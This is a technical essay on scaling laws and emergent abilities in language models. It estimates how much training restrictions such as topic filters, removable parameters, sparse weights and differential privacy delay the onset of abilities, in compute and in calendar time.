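A model's overall score can stay flat while it improves on some questions and gets worse on others. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on MMLU and sorted its questions into ten groups by difficulty. They measured performance by the squared difference between 1 and the probability given to the correct option, which captures even small changes. As training compute grew, performance on the easiest questions improved, then worsened,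 then improved again. On harder questions it tended to worsen first and improve later. The two trends roughly cancelled out until performance on the easy questions began to improve for the second time, which is about where overall accuracy began to climb. Five tasks from BIG-bench, including arithmetic and questions in Persian, showed the pattern to varying degrees.

For the hard questions, Wu and Lo suggest that models first learn a simpler task that misleads them. One MMLU question asks which way heat does not flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models gave a relatively high probability to an answer that would be right without the word "not". They gave the correct answer an average probability of 18%, less than blind guessing would give it. For the easy questions, the proposed explanation is double descent, a pattern in which test error falls as networks grow, rises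 as they overfit, and then falls again with further growth.

Wu and Lo's grouping of the questions may produce part of the pattern. They call a question easy if the models below the onset did well on it, then plot those same models' scores. A very weak model spreads its probability almost evenly over the options. As models put more probability on one option without having learned more, they favour the right option on some questions and a wrong one on others by chance, so scores would rise on the "easy" group and fall on the "hard" one. One question from the easiest group asks roughly how many Americans favoured the Social Security Act in 1935, and small models seem unlikely to have learned the answer.

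Even so, scores on each group may show changes that the total score does not. Wu and Lo fitted separate curves to easy and hard questions, using only models below the onset, and averaged the two extrapolations. They report that this predicted the later rise well on MMLU, arithmetic and the Persian questions. A developer could compare a restricted and an unrestricted small model on each group in the same way, and might find a difference while both still score at chance overall.

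Cancellation alone does not link the onset to a particular average loss. Wu and Lo plotted scores against compute, and their explanation is about how models answer certain questions. If a restriction made a model rely on a misleading shortcut for longer, its scores would begin to rise later, but its average loss might barely change, because text resembling those questions is a tiny part of the pretraining data.

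### The search for an attention pattern

When a transformer predicts the next token, components called attention heads give each earlier token a weight that sets how much the head draws on it. Many tasks need a sparse pattern, in which most of the weight falls on a few tokens. To repeat a string of digits, for instance, the model has to find where the current digit occurred before and use the digit that came after it.

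Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, argue that abilities begin abruptly because sparse attention patterns are hard to find. They examined Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using ten seeds per size, and looked for the first checkpoint at which each model's most likely next token was the correct one. On a repetition task, all ten models at each of the two largest sizes succeeded by the end of training, but some of the smaller ones never did. Models of the same size began to succeed at different steps, and larger models began earlier on average. The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints, so the abruptness does not come from pass-or-fail scoring.

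To test whether attention was the cause, the researchers copied the attention patterns of the 16 heads with the largest effect from the first successful checkpoint into the checkpoint before it, leaving the rest of the earlier model unchanged. This recovered most of the difference in performance. The ability therefore appeared earlier, but only by one checkpoint, which for most of the run is 1,000 of 143,000 training steps. The rest of the network was evidently almost ready by then, but the experiment does not show how long it had been ready.

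The same method worked on three other tasks: completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and naming the right one of two people in a sentence. Michaud and colleagues had already identified the numbered-list skill in Pythia, but they had only one run per model size and warned that sudden drops in loss on single tokens could be noise. With ten seeds, noise is a less likely explanation for the numbered-list skill.

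Baherwani and colleagues used artificial data, so they knew the correct attention pattern and could help models find it. In one task, each cell in a row depends on a cell and its two neighbours in the previous row. With rows of 512 cells, models made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers biased the heads towards the right cells, the initial plateau lasted only about 100 steps. Longer rows lengthened the plateau, but more rules or colours usually did not. Adding heads also improved learning, perhaps because each head searches separately.

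A restriction on the architecture could therefore delay an ability by leaving the model fewer heads. How much this raised the average loss would depend on how widely the model uses the missing pattern. Text is full of repetition, so a model that learned copying late would probably have a visibly higher loss, but lacking a pattern that serves one rare task would hardly change it. Patching supports this only indirectly, because it supplies a pattern instead of withholding one. Suppressing an attention structure during training is a more direct test.

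The training data can also make the search easier. Baherwani and colleagues trained some 160-million-parameter models on artificial sequences before training them on text. These models tended to complete repeated words earlier than models that began with text, but they did not consistently do better on numbered lists. They also reached a lower loss, so the comparison does not show that an ability can change independently of the average loss.

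The researchers acknowledge that they studied elementary tasks and models with fewer than a billion parameters. They also measured onset one prompt at a time, because different prompts for the same task had somewhat different onsets. A benchmark with thousands of questions averages over many onsets, so its score could climb gradually even if the model abruptly learned to answer each question. This would fit the gradual climb that Du and colleagues saw below a loss of 2.2.

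### Onset as a probability

If finding the right pattern depends on luck, compute determines only how likely a model is to have an ability. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) measured this likelihood in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 random seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the scores fell into a low cluster and a high one. As models became larger, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually, but the most common score jumped. A researcher who trained only one model per size would probably have seen the jump.

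There was also a real threshold at a smaller size. The high cluster was absent in the smallest models and appeared suddenly once they had three layers or, when the researchers varied the width instead, two heads per layer. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity for the task. A restriction that took a model below such a minimum would prevent the ability however long training lasted, while one that left the model above it would only change the odds of the ability emerging. The clusters also remained when the team replaced accuracy with a continuous measure based on the loss.

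Pretraining a large language model this many times would cost too much, so for MMLU the researchers started from pretrained Qwen2.5 models. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then trained the models further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions, with 80 random resets per mixture. When 5% of the mixture was MMLU, most of the 0.5-billion-parameter models scored close to zero. At 10%, one cluster stayed near zero and another scored 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 scored around chance or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter models reached that level at 10%.

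This shows that a change in the data can shift the odds, but it provides little evidence about what the models know. A model that always gives a valid answer scores about 25% by guessing, so the models in the low cluster had not learned the answer format. The experiment also repairs a trained model, which may differ from learning the ability for the first time.

The distribution of training loss across 80 seeds had a single, nearly symmetric peak, while the loss on MMLU formed clusters. This suggests that models with similar average losses can differ sharply in one ability. It isn't proof, because a single peak can still be wide, and the successful models could all be on its low-loss side. Plotting each model's MMLU score against its training loss would show whether they are.

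If onset depends on chance, comparing single runs can mislead. Suppose that at some amount of compute, 70% of unrestricted models have an ability and 50% of restricted ones do. If a developer trains one of each, there is a 50% chance that both or neither will have the ability, a 35% chance that only the unrestricted model will, and a 15% chance that only the restricted one will, which would wrongly suggest that the restriction helped. The compute delay factor is still well defined if onset means the compute at which half of all seeds succeed, but measuring it would take many runs.

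Strong randomness is hard to reconcile with the loss threshold shared by the three long runs of Du and colleagues. Luck may matter less in models of that size, because larger models find the necessary patterns more reliably. Averaging over thousands of exam questions would also hide some of the variation.

### When the average loss determines the onset

These mechanisms can operate together. An attention pattern may be one of the skills that a model learns in order of frequency, and a task may require several patterns at once. The quantization model links onset to average loss most closely, provided that the restriction doesn't change the order of the skills. Arora and Goyal's theory links them more loosely, because the relationship holds for most combinations of skills but not necessarily for a given one. In both cases, a restriction that slows all learning about equally should leave the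 loss threshold roughly unchanged, and the loss penalty then determines the delay.

Cancellation and the search for attention patterns do not require any particular average loss, so an ability could appear earlier or later while the average barely changes. The quantization model also allows this if a data filter makes one skill rarer. A small loss penalty is therefore least informative about narrow restrictions, such as a filter that removes a single topic. The developer may want to keep an ability that depends on that topic, and the average loss could reflect almost none of that ability's delay.

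## How a small loss penalty becomes a delay in compute

If a restriction doesn't change the loss threshold, a scaling law can be used to convert the loss penalty into a delay. The law gives the compute at which each model reaches the threshold (its onset), and the compute delay factor k is the restricted model's onset divided by the unrestricted model's. The delay depends on how the penalty changes as training scales up. A restriction could add a fixed amount to the loss, waste a fixed share of the compute, or make the loss fall more slowly. All of these can produce the same penalty in a small model but very different delays in a large one.

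### The onset of an unrestricted model

Assume that the developer always splits compute between parameters and data in the best way. The loss then follows

L(C) = E + K·C^(−γ)

The ability begins when L(C) equals the threshold η. Subtracting the floor E from both sides leaves the gap to the floor, g = η − E:

K·C^(−γ) = g

Solving for C gives the onset:

C = (K/g)^(1/γ)

This is the calculation that gave Du and colleagues their size threshold, with compute in place of parameters.

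The power 1/γ is large. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a floor of 1.69 nats and exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, which makes γ about 0.154 and 1/γ about 6.5. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a study of how training became more efficient between 2012 and 2023, write the same fit as a formula for compute:

C = 5.4 × 10^19 / (L − 1.69)^6.5

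Halving the gap therefore multiplies the compute at onset by about 90. Close to the floor, even a large increase in compute hardly lowers the loss. With ten times the compute, a model 0.51 nats above the floor improves by 0.15 nats, while one 0.10 nats above it improves by only 0.03.

### A fixed addition to the loss

Suppose the restriction raises the loss by the same δ at every amount of compute:

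L(C) = E + δ + K·C^(−γ)

The restricted model reaches the threshold when K·C^(−γ) = g − δ, so its onset is (K/(g − δ))^(1/γ). Dividing by the unrestricted onset cancels K:

k = (1 − δ/g)^(−1/γ)

For a given γ, the delay depends only on the ratio of the penalty to the gap, δ/g. With the Chinchilla fit, a penalty of 10% of the gap doubles the compute needed, 30% multiplies it by ten, and 50% multiplies it by about 90. As δ approaches g, k grows without limit. If δ is equal to or larger than g, the ability never appears, because the restricted model's loss floor is at or above the threshold.

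The table gives k for three thresholds and four penalties.

| Threshold (nats) | Gap to the floor | Unrestricted onset (FLOP) | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.02 | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.20 | 0.51 | 4.3 × 10^21 | 1.14 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| 1.90 | 0.21 | 1.4 × 10^24 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 67 |
| 1.79 | 0.10 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 2.0 | 4.3 | 91 | never |

These thresholds are only illustrations. The 2.20 in the first row resembles the threshold of about 2.2 that Du and colleagues found, but theirs applies only to their corpus and tokenizer. It could be more or less than 0.51 nats above that corpus's floor.

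A penalty of 0.05 nats lowers the typical probability of the right token by about 5%. For an ability that begins at 2.20 nats, this doubles the compute needed to reach it. For one that begins at 1.79, it moves the onset from 1.7 × 10^26 to about 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP. The latter figure is roughly thirty times the training compute that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates for xAI's Grok 4. A restriction that barely delays an early ability may therefore still cause a long delay for abilities that begin at a lower loss.

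The same applies to a single ability as it improves, since a model is still close to guessing when the ability first appears. If the ability begins at a loss of 2.20 but becomes useful only at 2.00, a penalty of 0.05 nats delays the onset by a factor of 2.0 in compute and useful performance by a factor of 3.1.

If the loss penalties from several restrictions add, the combined delay is larger than the product of the separate delays. At the 1.90 threshold, a penalty of 0.05 nats multiplies the compute needed by 5.9. Two restrictions that each carry this penalty multiply it by 67, almost twice the product of the separate factors (about 35). At the 1.79 threshold, the ability is still reachable under either restriction alone, but not under both.

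A penalty stays fixed like this if the restriction withholds information that the model needs for its predictions. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) divides the loss floor into a part that extra context can remove and a part that it cannot. If a task requires a loss below the second part, no combination of scaling and added context is enough. By the same reasoning, limiting a model to very little preceding text would raise its floor, and more compute would not lower it.

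A limit on the amount of data also raises the floor, from E to E + B/D^β. With 10 trillion tokens, no repetition, and the constants of Hoffmann and colleagues, the new floor is about 1.78 nats, 0.09 above the old one. Loss would approach this floor along a different curve, since only the number of parameters can still grow, so the factors in the table would not be exact. But an ability with a threshold of 1.75 could not emerge until the developer found more data or a way to get more out of the same data.

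### A constant compute factor

Other restrictions make training less efficient without changing what the model could eventually learn. If each token teaches the restricted model only 90% as much, for example, D in the scaling law becomes 0.9D. The developer can make up for this with 1/0.9 = 1.11 times as many tokens, which takes 1.11 times the compute. This holds at any loss, so the delay is the same for every ability. In general, the restricted model behaves like an unrestricted one with a smaller budget:

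L(C) = E + K·(C/k)^(−γ)

The earlier sketch of two onset curves assumed a constant factor of ten. Subtracting the unrestricted loss gives the penalty:

δ(C) = (k^γ − 1)·K·C^(−γ)

The penalty is a constant fraction of the loss above the floor, so it shrinks as compute grows. For k = 2 the fraction is about 11%, which makes the penalty 0.057 nats when the unrestricted model is 0.51 nats above the floor and 0.011 nats when it is 0.10 above. The restricted model would still need twice the compute to match the unrestricted model, but a developer who tracked only the penalty might conclude that the restriction was becoming harmless.

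Researchers often find this pattern when they change the architecture or the optimizer. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) reports that such changes shifted the learning curves for translation, language modeling, image processing and speech recognition but did not change their exponents. *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (2022) similarly reports that most of the changes it tested in machine translation, including changes to the data, multiplied the loss by a constant and barely affected the exponent, so more data could compensate for a higher loss.

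Both studies measured performance against the amount of data, but the result should also hold for compute. The exponent γ depends only on the exponents for parameters and data, so if a restriction multiplies the parameter and data terms of the scaling law by constants, γ stays the same and k is constant.

Gundlach and colleagues measured this against compute, using models with at most 29 million parameters. They compared a modern transformer with a "retro" version that replaced four components, such as the activation function and the encoding of word positions, with older ones. The exponents were 0.093 and 0.089, which they treated as practically the same. The exponent also differed little between two common optimizers, Adam and SGD. Most individual changes affected efficiency by less than a factor of two.

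Multiplying such factors can overstate their joint effect. Gundlach and colleagues found that all the changes they had studied, including the move to transformers from an older type of network, together improved efficiency by a factor of 7.9, while the product of the separate improvements was 21.7. A developer who adopts several restrictions of this kind might face a shorter delay than the individual tests suggest. If each restriction instead adds a fixed amount to the loss, the combined delay is longer than those tests suggest.

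### A smaller scaling exponent

If the small difference between 0.093 and 0.089 is real, the retro model falls further behind as compute grows. The compute factor between the two models would increase by about 70% over five orders of magnitude.

To see why, suppose that the restricted model has the same floor but a smaller exponent, γ′. Its loss curve crosses the unrestricted one at exactly one amount of compute, C₀. Let x be the loss above the floor at that point. To reach the threshold, both models have to reduce x to g. The unrestricted model needs (x/g)^(1/γ) times C₀, and the restricted model needs (x/g)^(1/γ′) times C₀. Dividing the restricted model's compute by the unrestricted model's onset, C, gives

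k = (C/C₀)^(γ/γ′ − 1)

The delay factor is larger for abilities that need more compute to appear in the unrestricted model. If γ is 0.154 and γ′ is 0.140, the power is 0.1, so the delay factor is 2 for an ability whose unrestricted onset is a thousand times C₀ and 4 for one at a million times C₀. The delay is always finite because both models approach the same loss floor. Below C₀, the restricted model has the lower loss, so small experiments could make the restriction look helpful.

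The clearest example in language modeling is the transformer's predecessor, the LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward. Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for transformers. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss 3.4 nats above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 nats above it. They extrapolated a factor of about 77 at 2017 compute levels. A safety rule that prohibited attention and required a recurrent network might have a similar effect, though newer recurrent designs may scale better than the plain LSTM they tested.

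Long extrapolations of this kind are sensitive to the exponents used. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold from all the changes up to 2023. When they varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the losses at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the estimate ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

Restricting the data might also change the exponent. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) reports that switching datasets or adding noise to the inputs strongly affected the exponent, while merging the categories the network had to predict did not. The differences could be smaller for web text. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP. But these datasets are all broad samples of the web, so the comparison may not apply to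 a filter that removes a whole subject.

A smaller exponent can also be hard to distinguish from a higher floor. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) compares text-and-image models with and without a separate image-processing component. It fits a different exponent to each design but assumes a common floor, because both have the same data and objective. The paper acknowledges that this interpretation requires both designs to be able to eliminate their approximation errors with enough scale. A restricted architecture that can't eliminate them has a higher floor, and the delay for some abilities could then be infinite rather than finite but growing.

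The delay can also grow while the best attainable exponent stays the same. Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most additional compute on parameters, but the later Chinchilla work showed that this left models with too little data. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much compute this wastes if the Chinchilla law is correct. By their formula, the waste is a factor of about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and 7 at 10^23. A restriction that left a developer with too little data for larger models would force a similar imbalance.

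### The same small test with three outcomes

Suppose a developer trains a restricted and an unrestricted model with 5.4 × 10^19 FLOP each. By the Chinchilla fit, the unrestricted model's loss is 2.69 nats, 1 nat above the floor. The restricted model's loss is 0.02 nats higher. The table gives the delay if the penalty is a fixed addition to the loss, if it comes from a constant compute factor, and if the restricted model's exponent is 0.140 instead of 0.154.

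| Threshold (nats) | Fixed addition | Constant compute factor | Smaller exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.20 | 1.3 | 1.14 | 1.8 |
| 1.90 | 1.9 | 1.14 | 3.2 |
| 1.79 | 4.3 | 1.14 | 5.2 |

The constant factor is k = (1 + δ/x)^(1/γ), where x is the unrestricted model's loss above the floor in the test. This column has the lowest numbers because the penalty is a much smaller fraction of 1 nat than of the gap at a late threshold.

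In larger runs, the penalty would differ between these cases. The fixed addition stays at 0.02 nats, while the constant factor's penalty falls to 0.002 nats by the time the unrestricted model's loss reaches 1.79. With the smaller exponent, the penalty rises to about 0.044 nats at around 10^22 FLOP, then shrinks because both curves flatten towards the same floor. The penalty can therefore shrink while the delay grows. Tests at several amounts of compute are needed to tell these cases apart.

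### How much depends on the floor

The numbers for late thresholds also depend on the loss floor, which nobody can observe directly. When Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the Hoffmann team's data, they got a floor of 1.8172 and exponents of 0.3478 and 0.3658, which makes γ about 0.178. At 10^22 FLOP both fits predict a loss of about 2.14 nats, but they imply very different delays near the floor.

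With a fixed addition of 0.02 nats and a threshold of 1.90, the gap is 0.21 nats and k is 1.9 under the original fit, while the gap is 0.083 nats and k is 4.7 under the refit. The refit's steeper exponent shortens the delay somewhat, but its smaller gap lengthens it by more. The refit also moves the unrestricted onset from 1.4 × 10^24 to about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. At a threshold of 2.20, the choice of fit hardly changes k, which is 1.3 with the original and 1.35 with the refit. The threshold of 1.79 is below the refitted floor, so according to the refit no model would ever reach it, restricted or not.

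Even the refit leaves a wide range for the delay, because Besiroglu and colleagues give a standard error of 0.03 for the floor. If γ stays the same, the factor of 4.7 becomes 3.0 when the floor is one standard error lower and 14 when it is one standard error higher. This range probably overstates the uncertainty, because a fit with a higher floor usually has a steeper exponent as well, but a single number for the delay would still mean little.

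The exponent is uncertain too. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fits the same data in two ways. The standard formula again gives a γ of about 0.178, while a more flexible neural-network fit, which predicted held-out runs better, gives 0.16. With the refitted floor, the lower exponent raises the factor from 4.7 to 5.6. Gundlach and colleagues measured 0.093 on other text with a different tokenizer, and cite a study that found 0.092 to 0.106. At 0.093, a fixed penalty of a tenth of the gap would triple the compute instead of doubling it.

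The published exponents near 0.05, which come from fits without a floor, would wrongly give a factor of 8 for the same penalty. For six Pythia models, *On the origin of neural scaling laws* finds that leaving out the floor changes the exponent for model size by nearly a factor of two.

More small runs would not necessarily determine the floor. Hoffmann and colleagues found curvature in their results, so projections from their smallest models differed from those from larger ones. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) fitted a law of the same shape to success rates on maths problems. The estimated floor and exponent stabilised only when the fit included models within a factor of about 100 of the largest model's compute. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, are more optimistic about pretraining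 loss. They found that scaling laws hold even for thoroughly tuned models with 4 million parameters, but they also warn that small errors compound when extrapolating the loss.

A constant compute factor depends much less on the floor. In the test at 5.4 × 10^19 FLOP, the model's loss is so far above either floor that both fits give a factor of 1.14. The floor matters most when the penalty adds a fixed amount to the loss and the ability begins late, which is also when the delay is longest.

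### From compute to calendar time

If a developer's training compute grows by a factor of r each year, a delay factor of k corresponds to

12 · ln k / ln r months

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. At that rate, compute doubles in about five months and grows tenfold in about 17 months. The 90% interval for the growth rate is 4 to 6 times a year, so tenfold growth could take between 15 and 20 months.

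Better algorithms shorten the delay if they also work for the restricted model. They let a developer reach the same loss with less compute, so their yearly gain multiplies r. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this gain was 2.83 times a year from 2012 to 2023, and their own reconstruction gives about 2.1. The table shows the delay in months with and without these gains, and for slower growth in compute.

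| Delay factor k | Compute grows 2.5× a year | Compute grows 5× a year | 5× a year and 2.1× from algorithms | 5× a year and 2.83× from algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 4.7 | 20 | 12 | 8 | 7 |
| 10 | 30 | 17 | 12 | 10 |
| 91 | 59 | 34 | 23 | 20 |

The last two columns are probably too optimistic for a developer who already uses modern transformers. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the historical gain to replacing LSTMs with transformers, which helped more as compute grew. In their example, mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, seem to become 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs as developers scale them up. Their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at about a factor of two, so the yearly gain against that baseline is zero. A restriction may also rule out some new methods, and the restricted model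 then falls further behind each time other developers adopt one.

Growth in compute could also slow down. Epoch AI notes that the leading laboratories have expanded faster than the world's total supply of AI compute, and that their growth will depend more on total production once they hold a larger share. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5 times a year. If training compute grew at that rate, a tenfold increase would take two and a half years. If the penalty is a fixed addition as large as the gap, no growth rate helps, because extra compute does not lower the restricted model's loss floor.

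All of this applies to developers whose budgets keep growing. A university or small company that spends the same amount every year has to wait for cheaper chips or better algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. Without better algorithms, needing twice as much compute would delay such a developer by about 21 months, and needing ten times as much would delay it by almost six years.

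## Loss penalties measured for real training restrictions

Those delays all came from hypothetical loss penalties. Researchers have measured the penalties from a few real restrictions, using either loss or scores on finished models. These penalties range from about 5% of the training compute to a factor of a thousand. None of the studies tracked an ability as it rose from chance level in both a restricted and an unrestricted series of models, so any delay in its onset has to be inferred.

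### Matching models by loss

A penalty in nats does not by itself give the delay, so two of the studies compare models with equal loss. The researchers train unrestricted models with several amounts of compute and draw a curve of loss against compute. They then train a restricted model with compute C and measure its loss. From the curve they read off how much compute, C_b, an unrestricted model would have needed for the same loss. The compute delay factor at that loss is

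k = C / C_b

Suppose a restricted model trained with 3 × 10^20 FLOP has a loss of 2.50 nats. On the Chinchilla curve, an unrestricted model reaches that loss with 2.1 × 10^20 FLOP, so the compute ratio k is 1.4. Some papers instead report the share of compute that the restriction wastes, 1 − 1/k, which is about 30% here.

Because C_b is smaller than C, it usually falls within the range of the unrestricted runs, so any curve that passes close to the measured losses will work, whatever floor it assumes. The method can also be applied to one kind of text at a time, which lets a developer compare the penalty on medical text with the penalty on everything else. But it gives k only at the loss the restricted model reached. For an ability that begins at a lower loss, k could be the same or much larger, depending on how the penalty changes with scale.

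### Biology in removable parameters

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to produce a language model that knows little biology, as a stand-in for knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. Leaving out biology articles would still leave some biology in articles on other topics, so they instead steered the knowledge into a small part of the network and deleted that part after training.

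The researchers set aside one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in each layer. Training on an article labelled as biology updated only these parameters. For a tenth of the other articles, the researchers switched the set-aside parameters off so the model would learn to work without them. Training on the remaining articles updated the whole network as usual. In a companion experiment on Spanish instead of biology, training on unlabelled Spanish text still mostly changed the set-aside parameters, which is why the method tolerates some labelling errors.

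The restricted model had 254 million parameters and trained on English Wikipedia, where biology makes up 3.7% of the tokens. The unrestricted curve comes from models with 34, 64, 125 and 254 million parameters. Shilov and colleagues compared the two separately on biology, on neighbouring subjects (medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment) and on general text about culture, geography, history and society. The table converts their results into delay factors and includes two ordinary data filters with the same compute budget.

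| Restriction | General text | Neighbouring subjects | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology in removable parameters | 1.05 | 1.6 | about 100 |
| Filter for biology articles | 0.91 | 1.08 | 20 to 25 |
| Filter for biology and neighbouring subjects | 0.87 | 3.0 | 20 to 25 |

A factor below 1 means the restriction helped. The filtered models use their whole training budget on the remaining topics, so they train on more general text than the unrestricted model does. A developer who had already used up the available general text would gain less.

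The factor of about 100 is rough because the paper reports it as a waste of 99%, which before rounding could mean a factor anywhere from 67 to 200. The curve also has to be extrapolated slightly beyond its data, since the smallest unrestricted run used about 2% of the largest one's compute.

The penalty on general text is very small. The paper's calculation gives a waste of 5%, though 6% also appears in two places. If Wikipedia followed the Chinchilla curve, 5% would correspond to a loss penalty of roughly 0.01 nats in a run of this size.

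A simple estimate gives almost the same compute penalty as the measurement. The surviving parameters learn nothing from the biology articles, which are 3.7% of the tokens, and the deleted parameters make up about 1.7% of the model. According to the Chinchilla formula, when the split between parameters and data is close to optimal, removing 1% of either raises the loss about as much as removing 1% of the compute. The total penalty should therefore be equivalent to losing a little over 5% of the compute. If this fully explains the penalty, the restriction reduces effective compute by a constant factor and would delay every general ability by the same 5%. But a similar estimate for the first filter gives a gain of about 4%, and the measured gain was 10%, so the agreement may be partly luck. Testing larger restricted models would help to settle this, but the researchers measured the penalty at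 only one size.

The fitted curve is a pure power law with no floor, so it doesn't help here. Between 34 and 254 million parameters, curves with and without a floor would look nearly the same, so the 5% holds either way, but the two give different results for larger models. With the Chinchilla floor, a fixed penalty of 0.01 nats doubles the compute needed for an ability that begins at 1.79 nats. With no floor but the same slope at the scale of the test, the penalty adds only 9%, because scaling could still remove all 1.79 nats of loss.

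Implementation details can also matter a lot. Gradient routing, the earlier method that Shilov and colleagues modified, blocks the training signal at the activations (the numbers that pass between parts of the network) instead of at the parameters, which also disturbs the updates to other parameters. With the same heads and units set aside, gradient routing finished training with about the same loss as a filtered model that was only 20% of the way through. It therefore needed at least five times as much training compute as filtering to reach that loss. The true factor is probably higher, because the filtered model's learning rate had barely begun to fall at that point, and a complete short run would have done better. A developer who had tested only this version might have abandoned the approach.

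All these results are measurements of loss. The researchers acknowledge that models of this size are too weak for meaningful tests of dangerous abilities, and they did not test any abilities that emerge abruptly.

### Removing medical text

A filter can also remove single tokens instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used both kinds to keep medical knowledge out of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. In the strictest version, a placeholder replaced each medical token, and the model never trained to predict the original. For the largest model, this gave a delay factor of more than 7,000 on medical text, compared with about 30 for document filtering.

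The factor of 7,000 is less certain than the factor of 30 because it seems to require extending the curve below the smallest unrestricted run. At about 20 training tokens per parameter, the largest run used roughly 900 times as much compute as the smallest, so one seven-thousandth of the largest run's compute is about an eighth of the smallest run's. If the slope of the extension were off by 20%, the result would change by a factor of about 1.5, and the delay on medical text would still be in the thousands.

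Rathi and Radford trained a series of restricted models of different sizes, so their results show how the penalty changes with scale. The delay factor on medical text grew with model size because the filtered models' loss fell with a smaller exponent than the unrestricted models' loss. But the lines in this comparison also have no loss floor, so the cause could instead be that the filtered models have a higher floor on medical text.

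The trend could also reverse. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn the subject from the few passages that slip through the filter, or from examples in its prompt. In models of up to 521 million parameters, starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it around ten times less effective than running it from the beginning.

The loss penalty on other text was much smaller. The filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models matched the unrestricted one on MMLU questions outside medicine and biology, and those trained with token filters did slightly worse on biology. A penalty of a few hundredths of a nat could easily be too small to show up in accuracy on such questions. When the researchers made the filter more aggressive, so that it also removed more harmless tokens, the loss on other text rose.

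This study comes closest to testing for a delayed ability. On two sets of medical exam questions, the largest unrestricted model scored above chance, while the filtered models scored around chance. Smaller unrestricted models were too weak to give a useful signal. The result resembles the earlier sketch of two onset curves, at an amount of compute where only the unrestricted model has the ability.

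But Rathi and Radford did not train a filtered model large enough to do well on these exams, so the length of the delay is unknown. Without filtering, the ability probably appears by about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, the approximate compute of the largest run. If the loss on medical text determines when the ability appears, a filtered model would need somewhere above 10^24 FLOP. Nobody has checked this, and the models were trained further on other multiple-choice questions before the exams, which could also change when the ability appears.

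### Two restrictions with large general costs

Filters and removable parameters aim at one subject. Limits on the architecture, or on the gradients from every example, affect everything the model learns.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which most of the weights are zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has just a few connections, which makes it easier to trace how the model arrives at an answer. On simple tasks, the part of the network that performs the task was about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model with similar pretraining loss.

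The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, both to train and to run, as ordinary models of comparable capability. The paper measures capability by pretraining loss.

Much of this extra compute is due to the hardware. AI chips multiply whole blocks of numbers at once and gain little from zeros scattered among them. When only 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, nearly all of the multiplications are by zero. Better software and training methods could reduce the factor, but Gao and colleagues doubt that networks with this kind of sparsity will ever be nearly as efficient as ordinary ones. They think such models are unlikely to reach the frontier and suggest using them to study how language models work.

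On the Chinchilla curve, cutting effective compute by a factor of 100 roughly doubles the loss above the floor, so this is not a small loss penalty. If compute grows fivefold a year and the factor stays constant, a developer who trained only sparse models would be about three to four years behind.

It is unclear whether the factor stays constant. Wider models with the same number of nonzero weights had lower loss and simpler circuits, which is encouraging. But the researchers found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability, and they give a range for the factor instead of a trend. None of their 20 tasks tests for an abrupt onset. Each task offers two possible continuations of a piece of Python code, such as a single or a double quotation mark at the end of a string.

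Differentially private training guarantees that no single example can change the probabilities of the possible trained models by more than a set amount, which protects people whose personal details are in the data. At each step, the algorithm shrinks any example's gradient that is longer than a set limit, then adds random noise to the average gradient.

Google's VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters, was pretrained entirely with differential privacy. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, detected no memorised training text. The model scores 11% on TriviaQA and 39% on HellaSwag, while Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size, scores 40% and 61%. Part of the gap may come from Gemma 3's newer training recipe. The researchers judged VaultGemma about as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier, such as the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2.

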